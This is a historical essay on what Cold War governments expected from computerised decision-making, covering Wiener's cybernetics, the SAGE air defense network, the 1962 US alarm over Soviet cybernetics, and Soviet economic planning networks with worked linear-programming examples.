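# What Cold War governments expected from automated judgment

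## What governments meant by automated judgment

Automated judgment is the use of a machine to make an evaluation or choice that an official would otherwise have to make. Between the late 1940s and 1989, several governments paid for computer systems to determine whether bombers were on the way, what factories should produce, whether a war was going well, and what an enemy would do next. The United States and the Soviet Union started most of these projects, and Chile started one of the best known. The computers were slow and scarce by later standards, but some officials expected a great deal of them.

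Many of the ideas behind these expectations came out of a gunnery problem in the Second World War.

### Aiming at a moving aircraft

By 1940 aircraft flew too fast for the old methods of directing anti-aircraft fire. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on the problem with the engineer Julian Bigelow. In *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948, Wiener (1961) explained that an aircraft moves at an appreciable fraction of the shell's speed, so a gunner who aims directly at the aircraft will miss. The gunner has to forecast where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives and aim there.

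The simplest forecast extends the aircraft's present course in a straight line. This often works, because a pilot who weaves spends longer in danger. Once the first shell bursts, though, the pilot starts to dodge. A pilot who could dodge at will would be very hard to hit, but Wiener argued that pilots have much less freedom than that. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out or breaks up the aircraft, the controls take time to alter the flight path, and a person under fire tends to fall back on training. The aircraft's path so far therefore gives some information about where it will go next.

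Wiener and Bigelow wanted a device, the predictor, that would forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. If x(t) is the aircraft's position at time t and h is the time the shell needs to get there, the device computes a forecast p of x(t + h) from the values of x up to the present. The better their early designs followed a smooth curve, the more a small irregularity threw them into oscillation. To avoid this, Wiener and Bigelow started from the statistics of the flight paths and looked for the rule that minimized the mean square error, the average of (x(t + h) − p)². This problem had an explicit solution, and they could build apparatus to carry it out.

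The predictor did little for anti-aircraft gunners. The wartime research group concluded that conditions in the field did not justify special equipment for predicting curved flight, although the mathematics proved useful for smoothing data. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering calls the project unsuccessful and says it was important because it led Wiener to think about purposeful behavior.

Feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next one, was at the center of that thinking. Engineers had long relied on it. The Open University's *Machines, minds and computers* cites the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weights on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, the weights swing outward and close the steam valve, and when it slows, they drop and the valve opens again. Feedback can also fail if the correction comes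 too late or is too strong. A ship's rudder then overshoots one way and the other, and the swings grow until the steering fails. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever suffered from anything similar. He named purpose tremor, a condition often associated with injury to the cerebellum, in which a patient who reaches for a pencil swings uncontrollably past it.

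This similarity between a faulty rudder and an injured brain encouraged them to look for one theory of both machines and living things. In 1947 Wiener's circle named it cybernetics, after the Greek word for a steersman. Others soon applied it to firms, economies and whole societies. In that wider sense, cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organizations, with feedback as its central idea.

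### Calculation and judgment

Judgment means deciding which goal to pursue, what to give up for it, and which facts bear on it, whereas calculation works out an answer once someone has fixed the goal. For example, an engineer chooses a speed for an engine, and a governor holds the engine at that speed. The distinction matters for everything that governments later tried to automate.

The gun predictor comes close to pure calculation, since everyone agreed that the shell should hit the aircraft. But its designers still chose to square the error, which treats one very wide miss as worse than several moderate ones. A shell that bursts 300 meters away is no less useful than one that bursts 200 meters away if neither is close enough to do damage. A gunner might reasonably prefer the rule that most often puts a shell within lethal range, however far off its other shots are. This is a technicality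 in gunnery, but in economic planning the same sort of choice decides whether a country gets steel or housing. Likewise, a program that scores villages for security depends on someone's idea of security, which is built in before any data is entered.

At a conference in Moscow in June 1962, before about a thousand specialists, Soviet scientists argued about how far machines could go beyond calculation. A 1964 CIA study reported the exchange. The neurophysiologist P. K. Anokhin argued that a machine can solve only the problems people assign to it, using procedures people put into it. Viktor Glushkov, a Ukrainian cyberneticist, and the automation specialist A. A. Feldbaum replied that some machines already posed and solved further problems on their own while solving a complicated one. Glushkov thought that an artificial system could reproduce any form of human thought as a model of information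 processing. But he conceded that although a machine might be smarter than one person, or even a group, it could not be smarter than human society as a whole.

The example of a machine that sets itself intermediate problems on the way to a goal does not really answer Anokhin. Such a machine is impressive, but the example leaves open who chose the goal, which is usually what matters most to a government.

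### Reporting, recommending and acting

Officials could also delegate more or less of a task. At the lowest level, the machine reports by collecting data and presenting an assessment, and a person works out what to do. At the next level, it recommends a course of action or ranks several. At the highest level, it acts, and its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. A system that reports or recommends and leaves the choice to a person is a decision aid.

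Wartime gunnery was already automated to varying degrees. Wiener wrote that in some equipment the radar signal pointed the gun directly. More often, a human gun-pointer remained an essential part of the system, and the designers had to learn how that person behaved in order to account for the behavior in their mathematics.

The degrees of delegation are harder to distinguish in a command post than on paper. "An attack is under way" is only a report, but an officer who has a few minutes to respond and no other source of information may have almost as little room to disagree with it as with an order. The formal degree of delegation shows who has the authority to choose, but how much choice that person has in practice also depends on time, training and other sources of evidence.

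### What officials hoped to get

The most straightforward attraction was speed. In 1940 Wiener sent Vannevar Bush, who had built an influential early computing machine, a list of requirements for a faster one. He asked that no person intervene between the entry of the data and the final result, and that every logical decision needed along the way be built into the machine. The reason was that a slow step in a fast process wastes the speed of the rest. Computing machines developed along these lines, and the same argument applied easily to air defense, where the slow step was a person reading a radar screen.

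Governments also wanted machines that could calculate answers to problems too large for any office full of clerks. According to the CIA's 1964 study, Soviet officials considered decision-making machines essential to running an increasingly complex economy and society. The CIA's analysts distinguished two kinds of problem that such machines might help with. In the first, the data are complete but overwhelming, so the problem is by definition beyond human decision makers. In the second, the data are incomplete, as is normal in human thinking, but the analysts believed that in economic management and state administration these problems too were fast outgrowing what people could solve. The case for a machine is much stronger for the first kind, because when data are missing, somebody has to decide what to assume, however fast the computer is.

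Another hope was that automated judgment would be impartial, unaffected by ideology or anyone's career interests. This hope was especially strong in the Soviet Union after Stalin's death. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how scientists there used the image of an "objective, truth-telling computer" in their campaign for reform, and hoped to replace the vague, ideology-laden language of the social sciences with the precise language of cybernetics. American officials would later hope for similar impartiality from numbers in Vietnam, where they needed to know whether they were winning and had reason to question their own officers' reports.

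Finally, governments hoped to predict what an opponent would do. Peter Galison, a historian of science interviewed by Najafi (2003) for the magazine Cabinet, has written that Wiener came to see the predictor as, among other things, a "model of the mind of an inaccessible Axis opponent". Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, cite a more ambitious attempt by political scientists in the 1960s, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Allan Kessler's Crisiscom, a simulation meant to support decisions in international conflicts. The analogy with gunnery is weak in one important respect. Wiener could hope to predict a pilot because physics and drill left the pilot few options in the next several seconds, whereas a government in a crisis has days and many more options.

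### The alarm of 1962

Each side also wanted these machines because the other side might get them first. Soviet critics denounced cybernetics as a pseudo-science in the early 1950s. It recovered quickly after Stalin's death, and in 1961 the Communist Party's new program listed it among the sciences that would help build communism. Americans read what Soviet enthusiasts wrote about running the national economy as a single feedback system.

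According to Baltic Worlds, John J. Ford, who headed a CIA task force on Soviet cybernetics, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defense secretary's home in Washington on October 15, 1962. News of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted the talk, but officials still asked for more. Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to President Kennedy. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position.

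On October 20, at the height of the missile crisis, Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would bring "a tremendous advantage". He warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might use "self-teaching computers" to run whole complexes of industries by closed-loop control, in which measured results go straight back to the controlling machine. He wrote that "we are finished" if the United States continued to neglect cybernetics.

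In November the president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, for a panel of experts. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than operations research, the mathematical study of how to run an organization's activities, which American corporations were already doing. In his view, the Soviets had collected a huge amount of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to use it well. He added that computers might serve merely as "a mystical symbol of accuracy". Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who was also on the panel, recalled that it dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story".

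The facts supported the skeptics. A 1964 CIA report suggested that a site in Moscow had been selected for the center of an automated economic information system and that architects were drawing up plans. The institute responsible for developing the system had a few crowded rooms and no computer. It got its first one in 1967 and installed it in a local high school. The analysts had apparently mistaken the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticists for government policy. They became more careful on this point. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) described the planned national network as being at an early stage of research and development, while reporting that some Soviets expected cybernetics to decide the East-West contest.

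The alarm's effects are harder to identify, but it at least created an audience. At RAND, a research institute that worked for the American military, Levien and Maron (1964) wrote the primer *Cybernetics and its development in the Soviet Union* partly for officials and officers who had noticed the Soviet interest. From 1963, the Pentagon's research agency funded artificial intelligence lavishly. Baltic Worlds notes the timing but doesn't show that the scare produced the money, and Simon joked that his panel had been too honest to exploit the scare. The scare did make "cybernetics" a politically suspect word in the United States, which is one reason the label is a poor guide to who was building what.

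### The projects and the disputes

The word "cybernetics" also meant different things in different countries. The Cybernetics Society notes that the Soviets used it for control theory, computing, operational research and models of the brain, while Americans long reserved it for the engineering of feedback devices. A 1965 Soviet index of the field had more than 80 main headings.

Two of the major projects called themselves cybernetic: the Soviet planning network and Chile's Cybersyn. The American air defense computers, the Vietnam scores and the automated wargames did not trade on the name, and neither the warning computers nor the KGB's model of the balance of power depends on it for its interest. They belong with the other two because they mechanized an evaluation that officials would otherwise have made themselves. In order of date:

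- 1958: SAGE, a computer network for directing American air defense, enters service.
- 1962: Glushkov proposes OGAS, a national computer network for planning the Soviet economy.
- 1967: The Hamlet Evaluation System begins monthly scoring of security in South Vietnam's villages.
- 1971: Chile begins Cybersyn, a telex and computer system for managing state industry, which a coup ends in 1973.
- Late 1970s: The KGB, the Soviet security service, starts using a computer model of the correlation of forces, the Soviet term for the overall balance of power between two sides.
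- 1979 to 1983: American and Soviet warning systems produce false alarms, warnings of attacks that are not taking place.
- 1980s: RAND develops a wargame in which rule-based models, programs that apply written "if this, then that" rules, can play the Soviet and American sides.

The people behind these systems had different ideas of what a machine could do for a state. The case for SAGE rested on speed, because people could not plot bombers by hand quickly enough. Glushkov and his allies argued that a modern economy required more calculation than planners could do on paper. Stafford Beer, the British consultant who led Cybersyn, wanted computers to alert people to trouble and leave them to deal with it. Wiener, whose work had done much to inspire these efforts, warned against giving machines decisions whose purposes people had not thought through.

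Evidence can help resolve some of the disagreements between these views. American officers in Vietnam tried to score progress, and one can ask whether the score measured it. RAND's programmers had to represent an opponent with rules that a real opponent might not follow. Operators at warning centers had only minutes to catch the computer's mistakes, and it matters how they did it. The dispute over the KGB's model is about whether it steadied or frightened the men who received its results. The answers also matter now because governments are considering AI advisers, which are present-day AI systems that assess situations or propose and compare decisions. Governments want to know whether these systems avoid the old failures.

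## The case for speed and the SAGE air defense system

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of radars and computers that the United States Air Force used to direct the defense of North America against Soviet bombers. The first center opened in New Jersey in July 1958, and the last ones closed in 1983. In *The SAGE Air Defense System*, Jacobs (1986), one of its designers, called it the first military program to use a large, real-time digital computer.

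### Thirty minutes

Before SAGE, radar operators read positions off their screens and passed them on by voice to people who plotted them for the officers directing the fighters. This took time, and bombers were getting faster. Suppose a radar picks up a bomber 250 miles from a city. At 500 miles an hour, the bomber arrives in 30 minutes. If the defenders take 10 minutes to plot it, identify it and get a fighter into the air, the bomber has flown 83 miles by then. A fighter that leaves the city at 600 miles an hour meets it about 90 miles out, which may leave time for a second attempt. If the bomber flies at 1,000 miles an hour, the same 10-minute delay means the fighter meets it about 30 miles out, less than two minutes from the city.

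Large raids made the problem worse. An aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour travels more than eight miles in a minute, so a report of its position that is one minute old is wrong by that distance. A good crew could allow for this with one aircraft, but not with a hundred. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019), a history of these systems, reports that passing information by voice caused more errors and delays than anything else in air defense. The Air Defense Command, the part of the Air Force that guarded the continent, wanted each local center to follow 100 tracks at once by 1955. A track is the running record of an aircraft's or formation's position.

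The builders concluded that they had to automate the whole chain, from the radar to the fighter. Faster plotting alone would only move the delay to the next person in line. Wiener had made the same point about computing machines in 1940. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959), a guide to the SAGE computers, called the manual system "completely inadequate" against modern aircraft and missiles. IBM was selling the replacement, but even the officers who preferred a different machine agreed that the old methods were too slow.

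Nuclear weapons also raised the standard for air defense. In *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards 1998), a public talk on the history of SAGE, the historian Paul Edwards noted that the best record in air warfare came from the Battle of Britain, where the defenders shot down about 10 percent of the attacking planes. That was enough to win in 1940. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, even half a dozen bombers getting through would have been a catastrophe. Defenders facing a raid of 100 would have needed to stop about 95, and speed, though necessary, would have been far from enough to do that.

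In January 1953, Jay Forrester, George Valley and their colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran for the military, set out a detailed plan. They estimated that one computer could handle 600 tracks. The machine would do routine comparisons and calculations, while people would recognize complex patterns and deal with unusual cases. The commander would monitor and approve any machine decision that affected the safety of people and aircraft. If weapons or tactics changed, the Air Force could rewrite the program and keep the equipment.

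### The Michigan alternative

The University of Michigan had proposed a more modest system in September 1952. In its Air Defense Integrated System, an operator would still find each aircraft on a radar screen and mark it by hand. Special-purpose circuits would then follow the mark, and digital links would carry the positions between centers. This would eliminate most voice reports, the worst bottleneck, without much change to how the Air Defense Command was organized. The Michigan engineers thought it was too risky to plan on having a general-purpose digital computer in service by 1955.

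The Air Defense Command agreed with them. In October 1952 it asked the Air Force to go ahead with the Michigan system and to reconsider Lincoln's as a possible defense against ballistic missiles. According to Volmar, the command's headquarters knew little about MIT's progress and assumed that the digital system was much further off. The digital plan was also likely to be more disruptive, because it merged the work of local and regional centers at the computer's location.

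Forrester replied that Michigan's system could not be ready before 1958, whereas Lincoln's would be ready in 1955. Michigan also claimed that operators could call up whatever information they wanted. Forrester reasonably asked how they would know when to want it and, if they were to follow a standard procedure, what that procedure was. The same question applied to Lincoln's plan, which mostly left the answer to programs that nobody had written yet.

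The two systems never competed in a trial. In January 1953 MIT's president, James Killian, threatened to pull the university out of air defense work and proposed that outside reviewers compare the projects. Manufacturers showed little interest in building Michigan's design, and the Air Force dropped it in May, before the reviewers had finished. Volmar thinks MIT's prestige in the Pentagon made this outcome almost certain. He also considers Forrester's criticism of Michigan's schedule reasonable, so the system the officers preferred might have been late. But SAGE itself opened three years after the date Forrester had given, within the range of 1958 to 1960 that the skeptics had predicted.

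### One bomber's path through SAGE

The Air Force explained the system in a film, *In Your Defense*, which the organizers of the 1998 talk showed the audience. With the film and Lincoln's 1953 plan, a reader can follow a single bomber from the first radar echo to the attack.

In the SAGE system, a radar antenna turned four times a minute. When it picked up an echo, equipment at the radar site converted the echo to digits and sent them over a telephone line to a direction center, so nobody had to read out an aircraft's position. The direction center was a four-story concrete blockhouse with two large computers, one working and one in reserve.

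The computer matches the echo with earlier ones, works out the aircraft's heading and speed, and displays the track on a screen. It is supposed to complete a full cycle of work every 15 seconds, during which a bomber flying at 500 miles an hour covers about two miles. Tracking operators watch the screen and pass any track they cannot account for to the identification section.

There the computer compares the track with flight plans and any reply from the aircraft's identification equipment. An operator then classifies the aircraft as friendly, hostile or unknown. This is probably the most important human judgment in the sequence, because an off-course airliner may look much like an intruder.

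If a track is identified as hostile, an alarm sounds in the weapons section. The computer can recommend which weapon to use against which target. The senior director assesses the threat and assigns the track to a weapons director, who decides whether to send fighters. The weapons director then hands control of the interception to an intercept director.

The computer calculates a course to the point where the fighter should meet the bomber. Early versions of the guidance program ignored the fighter's turning radius, and programmers had to correct this. At first, controllers passed the directions to the pilot by voice radio. Later, a data link sent them to a cockpit display, and the designers also planned to feed them straight to the autopilot. The intercept director supervises and can step in. Once the fighter is close enough, it locks on to the bomber and fires its rockets, and the computer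 then guides the fighter home.

SAGE's computer measured, calculated and steered, while people identified the aircraft and decided whether to attack it and with what weapons. Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on connecting weapons to SAGE, said that a launch always required people at two levels. Edwards added that the designers had considered launching without them. The computer produced nearly everything the people in charge saw, though, and they had only minutes to question it.

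The Bomarc, a long-range antiaircraft missile that SAGE could guide, showed that people could lose control of a weapon through a fault unrelated to judgment. Earnest led the team that checked whether the missile could safely carry a nuclear warhead. Each launch site had a main telephone line to the computer and a backup. If both failed, the receiving equipment amplified the noise on the line into a random stream of digits. One of Earnest's engineers calculated that this noise would produce a firing command in a little over two minutes. To launch, the missile also had to receive a direction, speed and altitude within a limited time. Noise was very unlikely to supply these, so the missile would rise into firing position and then abort. Two weeks after Earnest's team reported the problem, this happened at a site in suburban Washington. A simple repair made the equipment shut down if the backup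 line was also bad.

### Writing down what controllers knew

Lincoln's 1953 plan suggested that 5 to 20 people could keep the whole network's programs up to date. In practice, each site needed a staff of about that size, on top of several hundred programmers at the System Development Corporation, which took over the work. The first operational program had about a quarter of a million lines. At its peak the effort employed 800 programmers, by some estimates a fifth of the world's total.

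Much of the difficulty was in specifying what the program should do. James Wong, who worked on it, recalled that the specifications were vague and incomplete, and that three programmers would interpret them in three different ways. A computer needs explicit rules even where an experienced controller could work from a vague instruction. The Air Defense Command and Lincoln did not finish a full written plan for how the crews and the computer were supposed to work together until March 1955.

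Rules were also a poor substitute for some things crews did without instructions. When a manual center was overloaded, people could ignore the least important contacts. Volmar writes that if a heavy load made a round of SAGE's work take longer than 15 seconds, the displays refreshed late, operators' inputs piled up, and radar data fell behind the tracks. In extreme cases the screens went dark, the computer lost inputs, and the tracks were too old to match with new echoes. These failures were most likely during a mass raid, the kind of attack SAGE was built to handle.

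### Trials and jamming

In April 1951, an MIT computer called Whirlwind guided an aircraft to an interception in a live demonstration. Lincoln then connected Whirlwind to a set of radars around Cape Cod, and by the end of 1953 this small version of SAGE was tracking 48 aircraft. IBM describes the 1953 trials as a search for obvious faults and says the 1954 trials were meant to measure capacity and accuracy. From 1955, a larger experimental installation was used to test the equipment's reliability, the programs and the crews' procedures. These trials gave good evidence that a computer could follow dozens of aircraft and direct a fighter to one of them.

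They are much weaker evidence about a war, because real bombers would have tried to blind the radars. The bombers could drop chaff, material that fills a radar screen with false echoes, or transmit signals that drown out the real ones. In his first week at Lincoln, Earnest asked a radar specialist what they did if the enemy jammed the radars. "Well, we shut down," he replied. Earnest said that SAGE could not track bombers that were jamming and dropping chaff, and that later attempts to fix this were improvised.

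Edwards charged more broadly that SAGE was easily jammed and that its testers "fudged" many trials to make it look as though it would work. He gave no example in the talk, so his charge is harder to assess. Volmar finds mistakes in Edwards's history but thinks his general criticism holds. Earnest's account of jamming carries more weight, though he gave it some forty years later, because he had helped design the system and was specific about how it would fail.

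Jamming is a problem for the argument from speed. In the terms of the CIA's 1964 study, SAGE was built for a problem with complete but overwhelming data. A competent attacker would have used jamming to make the data incomplete, and calculating faster doesn't help much when data is missing.

Earnest, who said SAGE "worked fine in peacetime", had two other complaints. The first was that nobody had specified what sort of bomber attack it had to defeat, so it could meet every technical specification and still fail as an air defense system. The second was the location of its centers. MIT had recommended putting them underground, but the Pentagon thought this too expensive. The Air Defense Command then put many of them on the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, which had the best officers' clubs. Soviet planners would have attacked those bases first, destroying the air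 defense centers as well.

### Missiles and the bill

In December 1955 the Air Force planned 46 direction centers at a cost of $1.161 billion. It completed far fewer; Volmar counts 22 installations, and Jacobs lists 24 direction centers. By 1962 the program cost $2 billion a year. Edwards put the total cost between $4 billion and $12 billion in roughly 1960 dollars, and Volmar cites an estimate of $11 billion. The Computer Museum History Center's announcement for the 1998 talk *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* gave $8 billion in 1964 dollars.

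Meanwhile the Soviet Union had begun investing mainly in ballistic missiles, which SAGE could not stop and which could easily destroy its centers. The Air Force planned to bury a new generation of computers hundreds of feet underground, but suspended the program in late 1959, when workers had started digging at only one site, in North Bay, Ontario. That center opened in 1963 with the older type of computer. By then the Air Force had closed five other centers, none of them more than four years old. After further closures in the late 1960s, six centers remained in service until 1983.

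The SAGE computers were very reliable, but by the time the Air Force got them, the threat they were built for had largely passed. Edwards gave their total downtime as between one and ten hours a year, at a time when other computers could be out of action for weeks.

### Why the Air Force bought it

Whirlwind began in 1944 as a Navy project to build a flight simulator. It eventually cost about $5 million, at least ten times as much as most other computers of the period, and the Navy lost patience with it. Forrester looked for other uses, and by 1948 his group had drawn up a 15-year, $2 billion plan for military computing. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, as the Navy was preparing to cut Whirlwind's budget by about 90 percent. Valley, who was leading a study of air defense for the Air Force, then heard that a computer across campus needed a sponsor.

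Volmar explains this with the "garbage can" model, which the organizational theorists Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In this model, problems and solutions arise separately in an organization, and people put them together largely because both happen to be around at the same time. Afterwards, people in the organization describe the result as if they had seen a need and set out to meet it. The dates support Volmar's explanation, because the Air Force signed Lincoln's contract in August 1951 but did not approve a formal statement of its requirements until February 1955. In 1963 N. F. Kristy, a RAND analyst, visited SAGE sites and reported a common saying that "SAGE was designed backward".

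Volmar goes too far when he concludes that "success" and "failure" are the wrong words for such a process. People often find good uses for tools invented for another purpose, but the Air Force told the public clearly what SAGE was for. Although Volmar explains how SAGE came to exist, one can still ask whether it would have stopped the bombers.

Edwards argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that SAGE mattered most as a symbol. He described a hope of enclosing the chaos of modern war within automatic, rational systems. SAGE gave people the impression of an active defense, which eased their feeling of helplessness about nuclear war. He made a similar point about the Ground Observer Corps, in which as many as 305,000 volunteers watched the sky from 8,000 posts. Commanders ignored their reports, which were nearly always useless, but the program showed the public that somebody was doing something.

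This explains SAGE's appeal to the public and to its designers better than it explains the Air Force's decision. Many senior officers resisted SAGE because they expected to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground and so saw little need for a continental defense. Edwards acknowledged this resistance, and said that civilian scientists and engineers pushed the project through and won the officers over later. His account and Volmar's are therefore compatible. The search for a sponsor for a computer explains how the project started, and the comforting idea that war could be controlled helps explain why it kept growing after the case for it had weakened.

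SAGE's defenders can point to the computer industry it helped to create. IBM received about $500 million to build 56 computers, its largest contract of the 1950s. The project advanced magnetic memory, data transmission over telephone lines and interactive displays, and it trained a large share of the first generation of programmers. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, drew on it. The historian Thomas Hughes compared SAGE to the Erie Canal, which served as a school for American engineers. But as Volmar points out, the Air Force did not buy an air defense system to train programmers, and nobody could have predicted most of these results in 1950. They also do not show that SAGE supported the industry better than direct funding of computer research would have.

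SAGE may also have deterred a Soviet bomber attack, but the lack of an attack does not show that it did. A deterrent only has to convince the enemy, so SAGE could in principle have discouraged an attack that it could not have stopped, if Soviet planners expected to lose too many bombers. But one would expect no attack even without SAGE. Volmar notes that the Soviet Union had no bases close to the United States and found long-range bombers expensive, which gave it good reasons to prefer missiles. The American bomber force also threatened retaliation whether or not SAGE worked. The case for deterrence would therefore need evidence that Soviet planners took SAGE seriously.

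### Two dozen descendants

Officers and members of Congress visited the direction centers to see the dim rooms and glowing blue consoles, and according to Earnest, everyone decided that this was the way to run a war. By 1960 the Air Force had nearly two dozen similar projects under way, including one to control the Strategic Air Command's bombers and missiles. They were known as the "Big L" systems after the letter in their code numbers. Later systems of the same kind included a worldwide network for the whole American military and an air defense system for NATO. Earnest thought most of them worked badly, with a few exceptions such as the system for controlling satellites.

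The projects also acquired a common name, "command and control." The American military's joint dictionary had no entry for the phrase in 1958, but by 1962 it defined it as the arrangement of people, facilities and information that a commander uses to plan and direct operations. Volmar argues that the new label made the projects look more alike than they were. SAGE tracked aircraft and guided weapons toward them, tasks that had a clear goal and required a lot of arithmetic. A headquarters deciding how to fight a nuclear war faced a much less definite problem.

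In 1960 about 150 specialists, many of them from the organizations that had built SAGE, reviewed the new systems in what became known as the Winter Study. Major General Kenneth Bergquist, who oversaw this work for the Air Force, said most of the systems seemed feasible and met their requirements individually, but they failed as a group. Different offices had designed them with little regard for one another.

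W. Thornton Read, a Bell Laboratories physicist who drafted much of the report, worried that choices engineers had made years earlier would limit what leaders could do in a crisis, and even which situations they could understand. He wanted designers to keep strategy out of the machines and give leaders as many options as possible. As Volmar reads the evidence, the existing designs could realistically support only one kind of nuclear war, an all-out retaliation on warning of a surprise attack. This limit came from two dozen separate projects, each with a reasonable case for speed, and the Air Force had never deliberately chosen it.

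## The case for calculation and the Soviet planning network

In the Soviet Union, the main argument for computers was the amount of calculation that economic planning required. The state owned the factories and told them what to make, and by the late 1950s some mathematicians and engineers thought that working out these orders had become too big a job for clerks. Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel who specialized in computing, proposed the first national network to do it. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, designed the most ambitious one, OGAS. Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, had already shown how to find the best plan once someone had specified the goal and the limits.

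### Balancing the plan by hand

Planners kept a balance for each important product, listing its sources on one side and its uses on the other, and tried to make the two sides equal. Changing one balance upset others. More tractors required more steel, more steel required more coal, and more coal required mining machinery, which contained steel. Staff working by hand could follow a chain like this for only a few rounds before the plan was due, so some factories received targets without the materials to meet them.

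Reynolds (2017), in *The Soviet web*, writes that calculation errors spread up and down the chain of command and carried over from one year to the next. By 1960 some 3 million officials were trying to keep track of the economy. According to one forecast, within 20 years meeting the growth targets would take a bureaucracy as large as the entire working population if planning methods stayed the same. The forecast was therefore an argument for changing those methods. Glushkov recalled that in the early 1960s the statistical and planning agencies still used mechanical calculators dating from 1939.

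### Kantorovich's method

In the late 1930s a plywood trust asked Kantorovich how to divide several kinds of wood among machines that processed them at different speeds. He realized that many planning problems had the same form and published a general method in 1939. It was an early version of linear programming, a way to find the best mix of activities when the goal and the limits can be written as linear equations or inequalities. He later won a Nobel Prize for this work. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, lists the work among the achievements of Soviet science under Stalin, before cybernetics became respectable there.

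Suppose a planner has 100 units of steel and 80 machine hours to divide between two products. A unit of the first product is worth 3 and takes two units of steel and one machine hour. A unit of the second is worth 2 and takes one of each. If x and y are the quantities of the two products, the planner wants to maximize 3x + 2y, subject to:

- Steel: 2x + y ≤ 100
- Machine hours: x + y ≤ 80
- Neither x nor y can be negative.

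On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided area, and a best plan always lies at one of its corners. Making only the first product uses up the steel at x = 50, for a value of 150. Making only the second uses up the machine hours at y = 80, for a value of 160. At another corner, both resources run out together. Subtracting x + y = 80 from 2x + y = 100 gives x = 20, so y = 60 and the value is 180, which makes this the best plan.

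The method also gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much one more unit of it would add to the plan's value. With 101 units of steel, the best plan becomes x = 21 and y = 59, worth 181. With 81 machine hours and the original steel, it becomes x = 19 and y = 62, also worth 181. Both shadow prices are therefore 1, but only within a range. Beyond 160 units of steel, for example, machine hours are the only limit and more steel adds nothing.

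Planners could use shadow prices to see which shortages were worth relieving. An official who could get more steel for less than 1 per unit, measured in the same terms as the plan's value, should do so.

### Ten hidden units of steel

The calculation is only as accurate as the 100 and the 80, which came from factories. Soviet managers had good reasons to understate their resources. A hidden reserve protected them when a delivery came late, and a manager who revealed spare capacity could expect a higher target the next year.

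If a factory hides 10 units of steel, the planner's steel limit becomes 2x + y ≤ 90. The best plan is now x = 10 and y = 70, and its value falls to 170. The computer's answer is correct for the figures it received. Both shadow prices are still 1, so the planner cannot tell from them that anything is wrong.

Other false reports distort the prices too. Suppose the factory admits to all 100 units but claims each unit of the first product needs 2.5 units of steel instead of 2. The best plan is then about 13.3 of the first product and 66.7 of the second, worth about 173. The shadow price of steel falls to two-thirds, and that of a machine hour rises to four-thirds. A planner who trusted these prices would put too much money into machines and too little into steel.

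Officials also exaggerated their results. Gerovitch writes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) that lower-level officials often distorted information to present a rosy picture. A manager could therefore understate capacity before the plan and overstate output after it, and faster computers would not have removed the temptation to do either.

### Kitov's proposal

In January 1959 Kitov wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about the need to develop computers. The letter was well received, and the leadership approved a resolution to speed up their production and use. That fall he sent the Party's Central Committee a bolder plan, now known as the "Red Book" project. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* describes it as a network of underground military computer centers that would work for the armed forces in wartime and could use their spare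 capacity in peacetime to solve economic problems.

The idea made sense for a country with few computers, since the military had many of the best ones and the staff to maintain them. But Kitov's report also sharply criticized the Defense Ministry for neglecting computers, and a commission from that ministry reviewed the report. The military did not want to mix civilian work with its own. Malinovsky (2010), a computer designer who worked with Glushkov, adds in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* that officials feared losing power. The Party expelled Kitov, and he lost his post. It is hard to tell how much of this was a rejection of the network and how much was punishment for the criticism.

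### Glushkov's OGAS

Glushkov knew what had happened to Kitov and went ahead anyway. In November 1962 he explained his ideas to Alexei Kosygin, then first deputy premier, who approved them and had him chair a commission. As chair, he could visit any minister, or sit in a corner and watch the head of Gosplan, the state planning agency, make decisions. In 1963 he visited at least a hundred factories, mines, farms and other sites.

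Most of what is known about these meetings comes from Glushkov. He dictated his memories to his daughter in January 1982, the month he died, and Malinovsky published them. They are detailed, but they are the account of a man who lost, and he describes nearly all his opponents as foolish or self-interested.

The economist Vasily Nemchinov had suggested a simpler scheme of large computing centers in the main cities, where officials would bring their problems and wait for the results. Glushkov wanted people to use the computers remotely. His institute in Kiev had processed data sent from a research ship in the Atlantic, so he thought Nemchinov's scheme was already out of date.

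His design had three levels:

- One main center in Moscow.
- Between 100 and 200 centers in large industrial cities, joined by high-capacity lines.
- Up to 20,000 terminals and small centers in enterprises, ministries and other local sites.

A factory would enter its figures locally, and the network would keep them in a data bank. An authorized user anywhere in the country could retrieve them after an automatic identity check. Figures normally passed from factory to ministry to Moscow, and officials at each step could delay or adjust them. Glushkov's system would let a planner look directly at the factory's entry, although the factory would still enter the figures itself.

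Glushkov also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments through the network. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, approved the rest of the plan but warned that this part would only stir up controversy. Glushkov took it out and described it in a separate letter to the Central Committee, which discussed it several times without making a decision.

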